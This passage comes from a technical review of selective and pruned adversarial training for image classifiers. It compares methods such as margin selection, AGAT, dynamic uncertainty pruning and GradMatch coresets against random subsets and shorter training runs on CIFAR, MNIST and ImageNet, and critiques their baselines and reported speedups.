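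The studies also use different baselines. Lee and colleagues compare a pruned set with the full data and find that pruning becomes less helpful beyond about a fifth of the data. Ramesh and colleagues compare easy subsets with random subsets of the same size. EasyCore can therefore outperform random selection with 40% of CIFAR-10 even if the full dataset would give a more robust model.

Results for PGD training and TRADES still disagree. With PGD training, giving more weight to images the model is unsure about lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, and giving less weight to hard images raised it under a similar attack. With TRADES, Fakorede and colleagues found that weighting by uncertainty alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.3% to 50.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 78.0%. The form of the loss may explain the difference. In PGD training, extra weight pushes the model to fit the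 label of a hard image under attack. The TRADES penalty contains no label, so extra weight there only pushes the model to keep its prediction stable, which it can do without memorising anything.

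## Can every example stay in training while only some are attacked?

Removing the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy slightly but lowered clean accuracy, because the model no longer learned anything from those images. Selective adversarial training keeps them. It scores the images, attacks a fraction ρ of them, and trains on the rest unaltered. Every image still contributes to clean accuracy, but the attack runs on fewer of them. But training on unaltered images can make a model less robust.

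### The combined loss and the ideal saving

Ye and colleagues add a loss on attacked images to a loss on clean ones. For a batch of B images and an attacked subset S,

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell(x_i,\,y_i)$$

Here δ_i is the perturbation that PGD finds for image i, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The clean term covers the whole batch, so an attacked image appears in both terms.

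Asante and colleagues apply the clean loss only to the unattacked images and divide both sums by B. With ρ = 0.25 and λ = 1, this gives attacked images a quarter of the total weight, compared with half in the first version.

Counting forward-backward passes gives the ideal speedup. With ten attack steps and ρ = 0.25, the attack takes 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 passes per image on average. Training on the attacked images adds 0.25, and training on the clean batch adds 1. The total is 3.75 passes, compared with 11 when every image is attacked, so training should be 2.9 times as fast. If the clean loss leaves out the attacked images, the total is 3.5 passes and the ideal speedup is 3.1. Any extra computation for the scores reduces these speedups.

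### Selecting by loss, or by sensitivity to noise

In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) build each batch from clean images and attacked copies of them. They update the model using only the half of the batch with the highest cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy was slightly higher than when training on the whole batch, and robust accuracy against PGD was about the same.

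However, training time fell by only 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds. The program runs 20 attack steps on every image before selection, so selection removes only about one of 22 backward passes per image. Mendonça and colleagues also timed an earlier method that ranks images by how stably a model learns them. It took 39,971 seconds, because it has to train another model first.

A score can save much time only if it is available before the attack. Gupta and Narayan, in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, use a quick test to choose which images to attack. They change every pixel by a random amount of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale, and separately draw a few random grid lines across the image. They do this three times and select the images whose predicted class changes, usually 30 to 40% of the training set. They repeat the test every four epochs. One training iteration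 in three uses attacked images from this subset, and the other two are ordinary training.

The reported speedups with FGSM are 3.5 on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the speedup is 1.2 with Free adversarial training, which reuses gradients from the weight update to build the attack. Running fewer attacks explains only part of the FGSM speedups. FGSM training takes two passes per image, so attacking in one iteration out of three reduces the average to 1.33 passes, a speedup of 1.5. The rest presumably comes from needing fewer iterations to converge, or from differences in the implementation.

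The robustness figures are also doubtful. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 86.1% with full FGSM training and 85.5% with the selective version. At the same budget, four fast training methods that Teymourian and colleagues compared reached 61.5% to 66.9% against PGD-10. The gap of about 20 points suggests that the attack in the first test was too weak to show whether selection preserves robustness.

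### Predictive entropy: attacking one class, or a fixed set of images

Most selective methods eventually attack most of the images, because the selection changes during training. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) instead fix the attacked set before training starts and never attack the other images during training. This lets them test whether robustness learned on some images carries over to the rest.

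They rank images by predictive entropy,

$$H(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

where p_c is the probability that the model gives class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. The probabilities come from an ordinarily trained network, and the score is an average over its training epochs.

Their main experiments limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This is smaller than the usual budget, which lets every pixel value change by 8/255 and so allows a length of up to 1.74. They measure robustness with AutoAttack and use early stopping, which makes their results more reliable than most in this area.

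Attacking a single class during training made the model more robust on the other nine. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other classes, compared with 17.1% for attacking only cars and close to zero for no attacks. Similarity between classes did not explain the differences, since attacking cars gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking birds gave 56%. Attacking classes with higher entropy, which are mostly animals, generally helped the others more.

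Attacking the 5,000 highest-entropy images in the whole dataset gave 52.1% robust accuracy over the ten classes, better than the 39.0% from attacking all 5,000 images of a single class, cats. The table shows the results for larger sets, in per cent.

| Images attacked | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1 | 91.9 |
| 10,000 | 59.1 | 91.2 |
| 15,000 | 63.3 | 90.5 |
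| 25,000 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| 40,000 | 68.7 | 89.4 |
| 50,000 (all) | 69.0 | 89.2 |

Attacking only half of the images lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points. TRADES reduced this drop to 1.3 points but also lowered clean accuracy to 84.3%.

Ranking the images by entropy helped little. Attacking a random set worked about as well as attacking the highest-entropy images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, though attacking the lowest-entropy images gave clearly worse results. On CIFAR-100, two other difficulty scores gave results within about a point of those from entropy. Losch and colleagues conclude that the variety of the attacked images probably matters more than how close they are to the decision boundary.

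With seven attack steps, attacking half of the images takes 4.5 passes per image instead of 8, an ideal speedup of 1.8. Unlike random selection, the ranking requires training the ordinary network, which adds about one pass per image for each epoch if it trains for as long as the robust network. This reduces the speedup to about 1.5.

With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, attacking only the hardest 10% of images left the model with 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues compare this to the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. More and smaller attack steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The problem did not occur when random or easy images were attacked instead.

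### Margin and gradient alignment

Ye and colleagues avoid the separate ranking run by scoring each batch with the model in training. Their first score is the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The probability of attacking an image is proportional to 1/|margin|, so an image with a margin of 0.1 is 50 times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 5. Because the formula ignores the margin's sign, their method rarely attacks images that the model gets badly wrong, which resembles the reasoning behind Bullet-Train.

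Their other score is the cosine of the angle between an image's gradient and the batch's average gradient, which is higher when the two directions are closer. They call this gradient matching, but it differs from the coreset method of that name. The four gradients used earlier were A = (2, 0), B = (1.8, 0.2), C = (0, 1) and D = (0.2, 0.8). Their average is (1, 0.5), and the cosines are 0.89 for A, 0.94 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.65 for D. The program is therefore most likely to attack A and B, which are near-duplicates, while a coreset would contain A and C. The gradients also come from clean images, so they do not show how an attack would change the update.

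Selection is random for the first two epochs because an untrained model's margins are not very informative. The table gives Ye and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.25 for the three selective methods.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-40 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All images attacked | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| Random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
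| Selected by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| Selected by gradient alignment | 73.48 | 32.19 |

Margin selection was ten points more robust than random selection and two points more robust than attacking every image. Gradient alignment was only two points better than random selection. On MNIST the differences were much smaller: 91.25% for margin selection, 91.14% for attacking every image, 90.77% for gradient alignment and 88.98% for attacking a random quarter.

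The size of the lead over random selection conflicts with Losch and colleagues' results. One reason to doubt such a large lead is that the random run also had much lower clean accuracy than the run that attacked every image. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues, so the random run may have trained badly for some other reason.

### Can a confident prediction be unstable?

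Asante and colleagues object that loss, entropy and margin all describe the model's output at a single point. Their method, Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training (AGAT), compares the output for an image x with the output for an altered version T(x) that still shows the same object. The score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta}$$

where f gives the model's class scores before the softmax and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The alterations include flips, shifted crops and erased patches. In each batch, the program attacks the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores.

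An image can have an arbitrarily large margin and small loss while the model's output changes arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof uses a classifier with two classes. The score for the correct class is A − nt, where t is the distance moved in a chosen direction, and the score for the other class is zero. The margin at the original image, where t = 0, is therefore A. If A = 10, the loss is only 0.00005. But if n = 1,000, moving by 0.01 reduces the margin to zero, so the image is very close to the decision boundary despite the model's confidence.

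The argument is correct, but it does not show how often this happens in trained networks, or that augmentation would reveal it. In the same example, if T moves the image at right angles to the chosen direction, the output does not change and the AGAT score is zero. Asante and colleagues prove that their score never exceeds the fastest rate of change in a neighbourhood that contains both x and T(x). So a high score is evidence of instability somewhere in that neighbourhood, but a low score does not rule it out. A flip or an erased patch changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the neighbourhood is much larger than the one an attacker is allowed to search.

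AGAT's experimental results are better than its theory suggests. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD-50, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST (pixels from 0 to 1) and 8/255 on the other datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The loss row uses the method of Mendonça and colleagues.

| Training | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust |
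|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.3 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All images attacked | 93.9 | 73.9 | 36.1 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Loss, 30% | 93.4 | 71.7 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Random, 30% | 91.7 | 72.8 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Margin, 30% | 92.3 | 73.8 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| AGAT, 30% | 93.7 | 76.8 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| AGAT, 20% | 93.5 | 74.4 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 12.9 |

On every dataset except MNIST, AGAT did better than attacking every image. Margin selection beat random selection by ten points in Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but by only half a point here, in another group's implementation. With 20% of the images attacked, the two methods were level.

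### Were the full-attack baselines well tuned?

The answer is probably no in either case. Ye and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with attacks on every image, had 38.0% accuracy against PGD-40. Teymourian and colleagues' 18-layer network, also trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255, had 46.2% even against the stronger AutoAttack. The best selective result, 40.25%, is also below 46.2%.

Another problem with Ye and colleagues' measurements is that their PGD-40 attack seems to have been weaker than a 40-step attack should be. Their ordinary model kept 11.55% accuracy against it, whereas the ordinary models of Teymourian and colleagues and of Asante and colleagues had 0% against PGD. Ye and colleagues also planned an AutoAttack test but give no results for it.

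Asante and colleagues' baselines are even weaker. Attacking every image gave robust accuracy of 36.1% on CIFAR-10, 14.2% on CIFAR-100 and 8.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Fakorede and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 47.9%, 24.8% and 18.1% on the same datasets under AutoAttack. AGAT's best results are also well below these ordinary PGD results. Even without attacks, the CIFAR-10 model reached only 83.5% clean accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the network Teymourian and colleagues trained.

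Short training runs would explain this. Asante and colleagues recorded the AGAT scores at epochs 8, 12 and 16, and the full-attack run on CIFAR-10 took less than 19 minutes. Models learn slowly under adversarial training, so a method that mixes in clean images could be ahead early on even if it would finish behind. AGAT's higher clean accuracy fits that explanation. Its results may show that selection helps when training time is short, but they do not show that attacking a fifth of the images gives a more robust model than attacking all of them.

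One-step training is also a strong alternative to selective training. It needs two passes per image, about half as many as attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached 79.1% clean accuracy and 48.7% accuracy against PGD-10. Selective training would have to do considerably better than 40% to justify its extra computation.

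### Time saved in practice

Ye and colleagues' selective run was only 1.3 times as fast as attacking every image (198.5 minutes compared with 255.6). If training time were proportional to the number of passes, the selective run would have taken about 87 minutes.

Asante and colleagues' timings, in minutes, help to explain the shortfall.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
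| No attacks | 3.3 | 8.1 | 64.7 |
| All images attacked | 18.7 | 36.6 | 230.2 |
| Loss, 30% | 24.0 | 23.7 | 250.7 |
| Margin, 30% | 98.6 | 95.2 | 452.0 |
| AGAT, 30% | 16.3 | 16.6 | 121.5 |
| AGAT, 20% | 16.1 | 16.0 | 114.0 |

On CIFAR-10, attacking 20% of the images with AGAT was only 1.16 times as fast as attacking them all. Reducing the share from 30% to 20% saved just 0.2 minutes, although it should have removed about a quarter of the passes. Most of the running time evidently doesn't depend on how many images the program attacks. The number of attack steps stays the same, and a GPU may take almost as long to run a step on a few small images as on a full batch.

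The speedup of 2.3 on CIFAR-100 is higher but questionable. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images of the same size, and Asante and colleagues used the same network and attack for both, so training times should be similar. The selective methods took about the same time on both, but the full-attack run took twice as long on CIFAR-100. Something other than the attack probably slowed it down.

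The times for margin selection are also strange. The margin comes from the clean forward pass, which training needs anyway, so it should be one of the fastest scores to compute. A run five times as long as one that attacks every image suggests an inefficient implementation rather than a problem with the score.

Selective training can come close to the ideal speedup on a larger network. Hua and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network with TRADES, using a version of Bullet-Train that attacked only the boundary images, 26% of the total. They measured a speedup of 2.7, compared with the 3.0 predicted from the pass count. A network this large requires enough computation per step to keep a GPU busy even with a quarter of the batch.

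### How clean training can undo robustness

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested what happens when the unselected images stay in training without attacks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared PGD training on a 50% coreset alone with PGD training on the same kind of coreset with the other half of the images added unaltered.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
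| CRAIG coreset alone | 80.4 | 45.1 | 148.0 |
| CRAIG coreset plus clean half | 84.4 | 39.8 | 152.3 |
| GradMatch coreset alone | 80.7 | 45.2 | 148.0 |
| GradMatch coreset plus clean half | 84.3 | 40.1 | 153.2 |
| All images attacked | 83.1 | 41.4 | 292.9 |

Training on the unattacked images, instead of dropping them, took only about five more minutes and raised clean accuracy by four points, but it lowered robust accuracy by five. That left robust accuracy below the result of attacking every image, which was itself low for this kind of network.

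A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a feature of an image points towards the correct class with an average strength of 0.5, and an attack within the budget can shift it by 1. The feature then averages +0.5 on clean images and −0.5 on attacked ones. If attacked images make up a share a of the total weight in the loss, the feature's weighted average is 0.5 − a. When a is below one half, the model lowers its loss by relying on the feature, and an attacker can then shift the feature to mislead the model. Training only on attacked images would teach the model to ignore the feature.

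Robustness depends on both the number of attacked images and their weight in the loss. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, attacking images from only ten classes, and then reused the network's features for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% when all images had equal weight and 30% when the attacked images had nine times the weight of the others and so made up half of the total weight. Even heavier weights improved this kind of transfer further but lowered accuracy on the unattacked classes.

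Normalisation may also be responsible. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance across a batch. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, argue that clean and attacked images have different statistics, so an average over both fits neither. They trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet using attacked images together with their clean originals. Its accuracy was 20.9% against a 2,000-step PGD attack targeting a random wrong class, with a budget of 16/255. Training without the clean images raised this to 39.2%. They attacked every image in both runs, so the clean copies must have caused the loss of robustness.

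Xie and Yuille then kept the clean images but gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked ones. The network reached 38.3% accuracy on attacked images when it used the layers for those images, almost as much as without any clean training. It also matched an ordinary model's clean accuracy when it used the layers for clean images. A deployed model cannot achieve both results, however, because it has no way to detect whether an image has been attacked and must use one set of layers for everything.

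*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) disputes this explanation. It reports that the difference in statistics is smaller than Xie and Yuille believed, and no larger than random noise of the same size causes. It proposes instead that clean accuracy and robustness are separate tasks that compete within one network. Separate normalisation layers could help under either explanation, because they also give each task some parameters of its own. They would add little computation to selective adversarial training, which already separates the two kinds of image.

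Another remedy is to attack the remaining images using little computation instead of leaving them clean. When Hua and colleagues attacked only the boundary images, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.5%, but accuracy against PGD-20 fell from 56.6% to 52.1%. Attacking every image with one-sixth of the TRADES penalty had a similar effect, with 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy. Adding two attack steps for each image that the model was expected to classify correctly under attack, as in the main Bullet-Train experiment, recovered nearly all of the lost robustness.

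## Does a chosen subset beat a random one or a shorter training run?

Choosing examples takes computation, so a selection method is worth using only if it beats both a random subset of the same size and a shorter training run on all the data, which are simpler. Ramesh et al. and Ye et al. both reported clear leads over random selection, but comparing subsets of equal size does not show whether training on all the data for fewer epochs would have worked just as well.

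### Why random subsets are hard to beat

A random draw of k from n examples includes each example with probability k/n, so weighting each chosen example by n/k makes the expected total gradient equal to that of the full data. In the earlier example, four gradients sum to (4, 2). With a weight of 2 on each chosen gradient, some of the six possible pairs give totals far from (4, 2), but the average over all six is exactly (4, 2).

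With thousands of examples, even a single draw is accurate. The typical error in the average gradient is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-k/n}{k}}$$

where s is the spread of the gradients between individual examples. For a random half of CIFAR-10, this is 0.45% of s. An ordinary training batch of 128 images has an error of about 9% of s, twenty times as large. When the subset is large, gradient matching can therefore improve very little on a random draw.

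This argument holds only if the model's weights do not depend on which images were drawn. After several epochs on one fixed subset, the model fits those images better than the others, so the subset's gradient no longer represents the gradient of the full data. Drawing a new subset solves this problem and takes almost no time.

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* adds that random selection favours no class or level of difficulty and is often competitive on large datasets with many redundant examples. It tends to do worse than other methods at pruning rates above about 90%.

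### Redrawing the subset amounts to training for fewer epochs

Suppose a program trains on a random 10% of the data in each epoch and does not reuse an image until it has used all the others. Ten of these short epochs go through the whole dataset once in random order, just as one ordinary epoch does. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that X epochs on a fraction r of the data are equivalent to rX epochs on all of it.

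Their convergence bound for ordinary training makes the same point. For N weight updates on batches of b examples,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L\|^2\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{\beta D}{N}+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\beta D}}{\sqrt{bN}}\right),\qquad N=r\,T\,X$$

Here T is the number of batches in a full epoch, D is the initial loss minus the minimum loss, β limits how quickly the gradient can change, and σ limits the noise in the gradient estimates. The left side approaches zero as training converges. The subset fraction r affects the bound only through the number of updates, and both terms approach zero as N grows, but the bound for gradient matching keeps a term for the average gradient error however long training lasts. Like GLISTER's, this proof assumes a smooth loss, which adversarial training may not have.

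For a fair comparison, the shorter run also needs a shorter learning rate schedule. Most schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so a run that stops early ends while the rate is still high. When Okanovic and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the usual computation, stopping early on the original schedule gave 83.9% accuracy, while lowering the rate ten times as fast gave 91.7%.

With the adjusted schedule, redrawn random subsets did better than all 22 pruning methods tested when each epoch used 10% of the data or less. With 5% of CIFAR-10, they reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for the best fixed subset. Part of this lead came from the redrawing, so the other methods were also allowed to change their subsets after every epoch. With 10% of the data, CRAIG then reached 80.3% and GLISTER 81.4% when they recomputed their choices each time. CRAIG reached 89.8% when images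 were instead drawn at random in proportion to its scores. With 30% of the data, some methods that drew in proportion to a score caught up, and the best reached 94.5%, compared with 94.3% for random subsets.

These are results for models trained without attacks. Robust overfitting could make a shorter run an even stronger competitor in adversarial training.

### Pruning by loss after a few epochs

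Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 models for each setting, the most of any comparison with random subsets. They used one-step adversarial training with a random start, on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for MNIST. They permanently removed images at the third epoch because pruning later saved less time without significantly improving robustness. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

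Their loss-based method removes equal numbers of the images with the lowest and highest loss. (Their pseudocode would instead remove the images closest to the average loss, which is probably a mistake.) The table shows the averages for CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation between models for robust accuracy.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
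| None | 79.7 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 30.2 |
| 20% at random | 73.3 | 39.6 ± 0.6 | 25.6 |
| 20% by loss | 70.7 | 37.8 ± 1.1 | 26.4 |
| 60% at random | 64.0 | 33.5 ± 1.3 | 16.0 |
| 60% by loss | 50.6 | 25.3 ± 1.4 | 16.6 |

Choosing images by loss was worse than choosing them at random at both pruning levels, and took slightly longer. With 60% of the images removed, it gave robust accuracy eight points lower, a gap far larger than the variation between models. Random pruning also lowered robust accuracy, by 11 points, while making training 1.9 times as fast.

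The abstract gives a loss of 8 points for removing 40% of the data, while the introduction gives 7. The table has no row for 40%, but its losses of 5 points at 20% and 11 points at 60% fit the abstract's figure better.

Kaufmann and colleagues did not test a 16-minute run on all the images, so their results don't show whether one would have kept more than 33.5% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained on all the data for 12 minutes and reached 46.1%, which suggests that it might have, although they used lower-precision arithmetic and tested against PGD instead of AutoAttack.

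Kaufmann and colleagues report that removing 60% of MNIST images based on their loss improved robustness from 70.05% to 70.11%. This is no evidence of a gain, because the standard deviation between models was over seven points, and even after averaging 30 models per setting, the uncertainty in the difference is about two points.

Loss-based pruning probably beat random pruning on MNIST, by 70.1% to 65.5% with 60% of the images removed and by 67.4% to 60.8% with 20% removed. Strangely, though, removing 20% at random did more harm than removing 60%. Catastrophic overfitting in a few runs could explain both this result and the large variation.

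### Why removing low-loss images does the damage

The loss-based method removes both low-loss and high-loss images, and the table does not separate their effects, so Kaufmann and colleagues tested each removal on its own on CIFAR-10. Removing only low-loss images greatly reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Removing only high-loss images mainly affected clean accuracy, with robust accuracy slightly below that of random pruning. Removing both kinds gave robust accuracy between those two results.

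One explanation for this is that removing low-loss images, which the model already handles well, leaves a larger share of atypical and mislabelled ones. If a fifth of the training images are hard, removing the 60% with the lowest loss raises the share of hard images to a half. Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation for the loss of robustness they saw after removing easy images.

Kaufmann and colleagues also offer a simple model that, like the theory of Lee and colleagues, distinguishes robust features from fragile (non-robust) ones. Each image has one robust feature and many fragile ones, which together predict the label well. The robust feature usually matches the label in one group of images and matches it less often in the other. A robust classifier relies on this feature alone, so its loss is low when the feature matches the label and high when it doesn't.

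Suppose the two groups are equally large and the feature agrees with the label for 95% of the images in one and 60% in the other. It then agrees for 77.5% of all images. The table shows how pruning changes that share.

| Images removed from 100 | Images left | Share where the robust feature agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 78% |
| 20 with high loss | 80 | 97% |
| 20 with low loss | 80 | 72% |
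| 60 with low loss | 40 | 44% |

In the last row, the robust feature points to the wrong class more often than the right one, so a model trained on these images would learn to associate it with the wrong class or rely on fragile features instead.

The model explains why removing low-loss images is harmful, but it also predicts that removing high-loss images should make the classifier more robust. This did not happen on CIFAR-10, probably because the model leaves out the harm from training on fewer images. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that removing high-loss images could help on MNIST, where a small subset is enough for high accuracy.

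### Uncertainty scores compared with random subsets

A better score can beat random selection, at least when it removes only a small part of the data. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, used dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much the model's predictions for an image fluctuate during training:

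1. Train a model on the full dataset and record, after each epoch, the probability it gives to the correct class of each image.
2. Compute the standard deviation of this probability over every window of ten consecutive epochs.
3. Average these standard deviations for each image.
4. Keep the images with the highest averages.

The scores worked best for robustness when the probabilities came from attacked images and an adversarially trained model. When these scores and scores from ordinary training were each used to remove half of CIFAR-10, only 37% of the removed images were the same.

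Nieth and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES. They used held-out images to choose the best epoch, which reduces the effect of robust overfitting on the baseline. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 per pixel value in the ℓ∞ column and to a Euclidean length of 128/255 in the ℓ2 column.

| Images removed | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
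| None | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 25% by uncertainty | 52.6 | 72.8 |
| 25% at random | 47.6 | 67.2 |
| 50% by uncertainty | 41.0 | 66.9 |
| 50% at random | 44.9 | 64.2 |

With a quarter of the images removed, choosing by uncertainty score beat random selection by five to six points. With half removed, it still beat random selection under the ℓ2 limit but fell four points behind under the ℓ∞ limit. The method removes images with steady predictions, which are often easy, so removing half the dataset this way may do the same kind of damage as removing low-loss images.

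The result also depends on the images. On 50,000 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, selecting by uncertainty score beat random selection even with half the data removed (48.5% against 45.4%, under the ℓ∞ limit).

These comparisons use the same number of images but not the same amount of computation. Step 1 is a 300-epoch adversarial training run on the full dataset, so scoring alone takes as long as the training it is meant to shorten. The reported speedups evidently leave out the scoring time. The smaller dataset can't fully explain them either, because removing a quarter of the images can make training at most 1.33 times as fast, but the paper's table gives 1.55 for selection by score and 2.83 for random selection. Perhaps the times are measured only up to the best epoch, in which case the model trained on the random subset reached its best epoch much earlier.

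To avoid scoring every image, Nieth and colleagues estimated the scores of new images from those of similar, already scored images. They used these estimates to choose one million images from a set of two million synthetic ones. They trained every model for the same number of steps, which comes closer to a comparison at equal compute, and the advantage of choosing nearly disappeared. Under the ℓ∞ limit, AutoAttack accuracy was 63.1% for a random million, 62.3% for the million with the highest estimated scores, and 63.6% when the highest scores were chosen within each class. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each setting has only one figure.

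*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further, but its adversarial training results repeat the 2024 figures, so they do not confirm them independently. Its new experiments use ordinary training. On ImageNet with half the images removed, computing every score and then training took 1,367 minutes and gave 59.1% accuracy. Scoring only a fifth of the data, estimating the remaining scores and then training took 687 minutes and gave 58.7%. Random selection, which needs no scores, gave 58.6%. Schmidt and colleagues point out that computing scores in the standard way takes longer than training once on all the data, so it saves time only if several later runs use the scores.

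### Half the data or half the epochs?

Dolatabadi and colleagues compared GradMatch, a gradient-matching method, with both random subsets and shorter training runs. With TRADES, GradMatch subsets gave lower robust error than random subsets at every size they tried. They report this only in a plot and do not say whether the random subset changed during training. GradMatch selected a new subset every 20 epochs, so if the random subset stayed fixed, some of GradMatch's advantage may come from training on more of the images.

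Their test of shorter training is more informative. They repeated the PGD experiment on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and halved every setting measured in epochs, including the learning rate schedule and the interval between selections. Robust accuracy in the table is again measured against 50-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training data | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
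| All | 120 | 86.3 | 45.5 | 2,713 |
| GradMatch, 50% | 120 | 83.5 | 42.2 | 1,364 |
| All | 60 | 86.8 | 48.9 | 1,024 |
| GradMatch, 50% | 60 | 84.3 | 49.0 | 523 |

Training on all the data for half as long gave higher clean and robust accuracy than either full-length run. With enough computing time for the GradMatch run in the second row, training on all the images and stopping sooner would have worked better.

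The times exaggerate this advantage. Training on all the data took about 22.6 minutes per epoch in the full-length run and 17.1 in the shorter one, although Dolatabadi and colleagues list the same type of GPU for both. They note that times can vary with the device, its drivers and the software versions. At the slower rate, the shorter run's 60 epochs would have taken about 1,357 minutes, almost as long as the full-length GradMatch run. The two runs therefore used nearly equal computation but still differed in accuracy.

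The longer runs probably did worse because of robust overfitting. It begins after the first learning-rate cut, as Lee and colleagues also observed, and halving the schedule halves the number of epochs after that cut.

Stopping training sooner therefore explains part of GradMatch's apparent advantage. The 60-epoch GradMatch run had 3.5 points higher robust accuracy than the full-length run on all the data, and used about a quarter of the computation. Nearly all of that gain came from halving the epochs, since training on all the data for 60 epochs reached almost the same robust accuracy. GradMatch halved the training time again with no loss of robust accuracy, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

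Even that saving may not require gradient matching. Training for 60 epochs on half the data takes about as much computation as training for 30 epochs on all of it, but Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test a 30-epoch run. They also did not halve the epochs for ResNet-18, where PGD training on GradMatch subsets beat full-length training by 3.8 points.

The pattern is the same on SVHN with a 30% subset. Against an attack with a Euclidean budget of 80/255, halving the epochs raised the robust accuracy of full-data training from 45.3% to 47.7%, and that of GradMatch from 45.5% to 47.9%. CRAIG did slightly better with half the epochs, reaching 48.9%.

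Changing the subset more often also seems to help. In the 60-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, CRAIG's robust accuracy was 48.9% with a new subset every ten epochs, 50.3% every five epochs and 50.1% every epoch. GradMatch's was 49.0%, 49.1% and 49.8%, respectively. Selecting every epoch increased training time by only about 11%, because the program used a one-step attack for selection.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also combined coresets with one-step training on a ResNet-18, keeping half of CIFAR-10 and reselecting every five epochs. Robust accuracy against PGD was 47.9% with GradMatch and 47.5% with all the data, and training time fell from 31 to 16 minutes. Clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Kaufmann and colleagues had a much worse result with one-step training, where removing 20% of the images at random lowered AutoAttack accuracy by five points. The two studies used different attacks, and Dolatabadi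 and colleagues could also bring back unselected images at the next selection. Training on a new random half in every epoch would provide the same variety without selection, so comparing it with GradMatch would show how much gradient matching contributes.

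## How large are the savings and losses when measured alike?

Published speedups for data selection are measured in different ways. Li and colleagues compare the time per epoch, Dolatabadi and colleagues time whole runs, and Nieth and colleagues leave out the training run that produces their scores. The robustness figures also come from attacks of different strengths. Comparing the methods therefore requires modeling the compute used in the whole run and keeping results from different attacks separate.

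### The cost of a whole run

Take one epoch of adversarial training on all the data as the unit of cost. A run of E epochs costs E without selection. With selection, it has w epochs on all the data, E − w epochs on a fraction f of the data, and m selections that cost c each:

$$\text{speedup}=\frac{E}{w+f\,(E-w)+m\,c}$$

The cost of a selection depends mainly on the attack on the full training set. If selection uses s attack steps and training uses K, then

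$$c\approx\frac{s+\tfrac13}{K+1}$$

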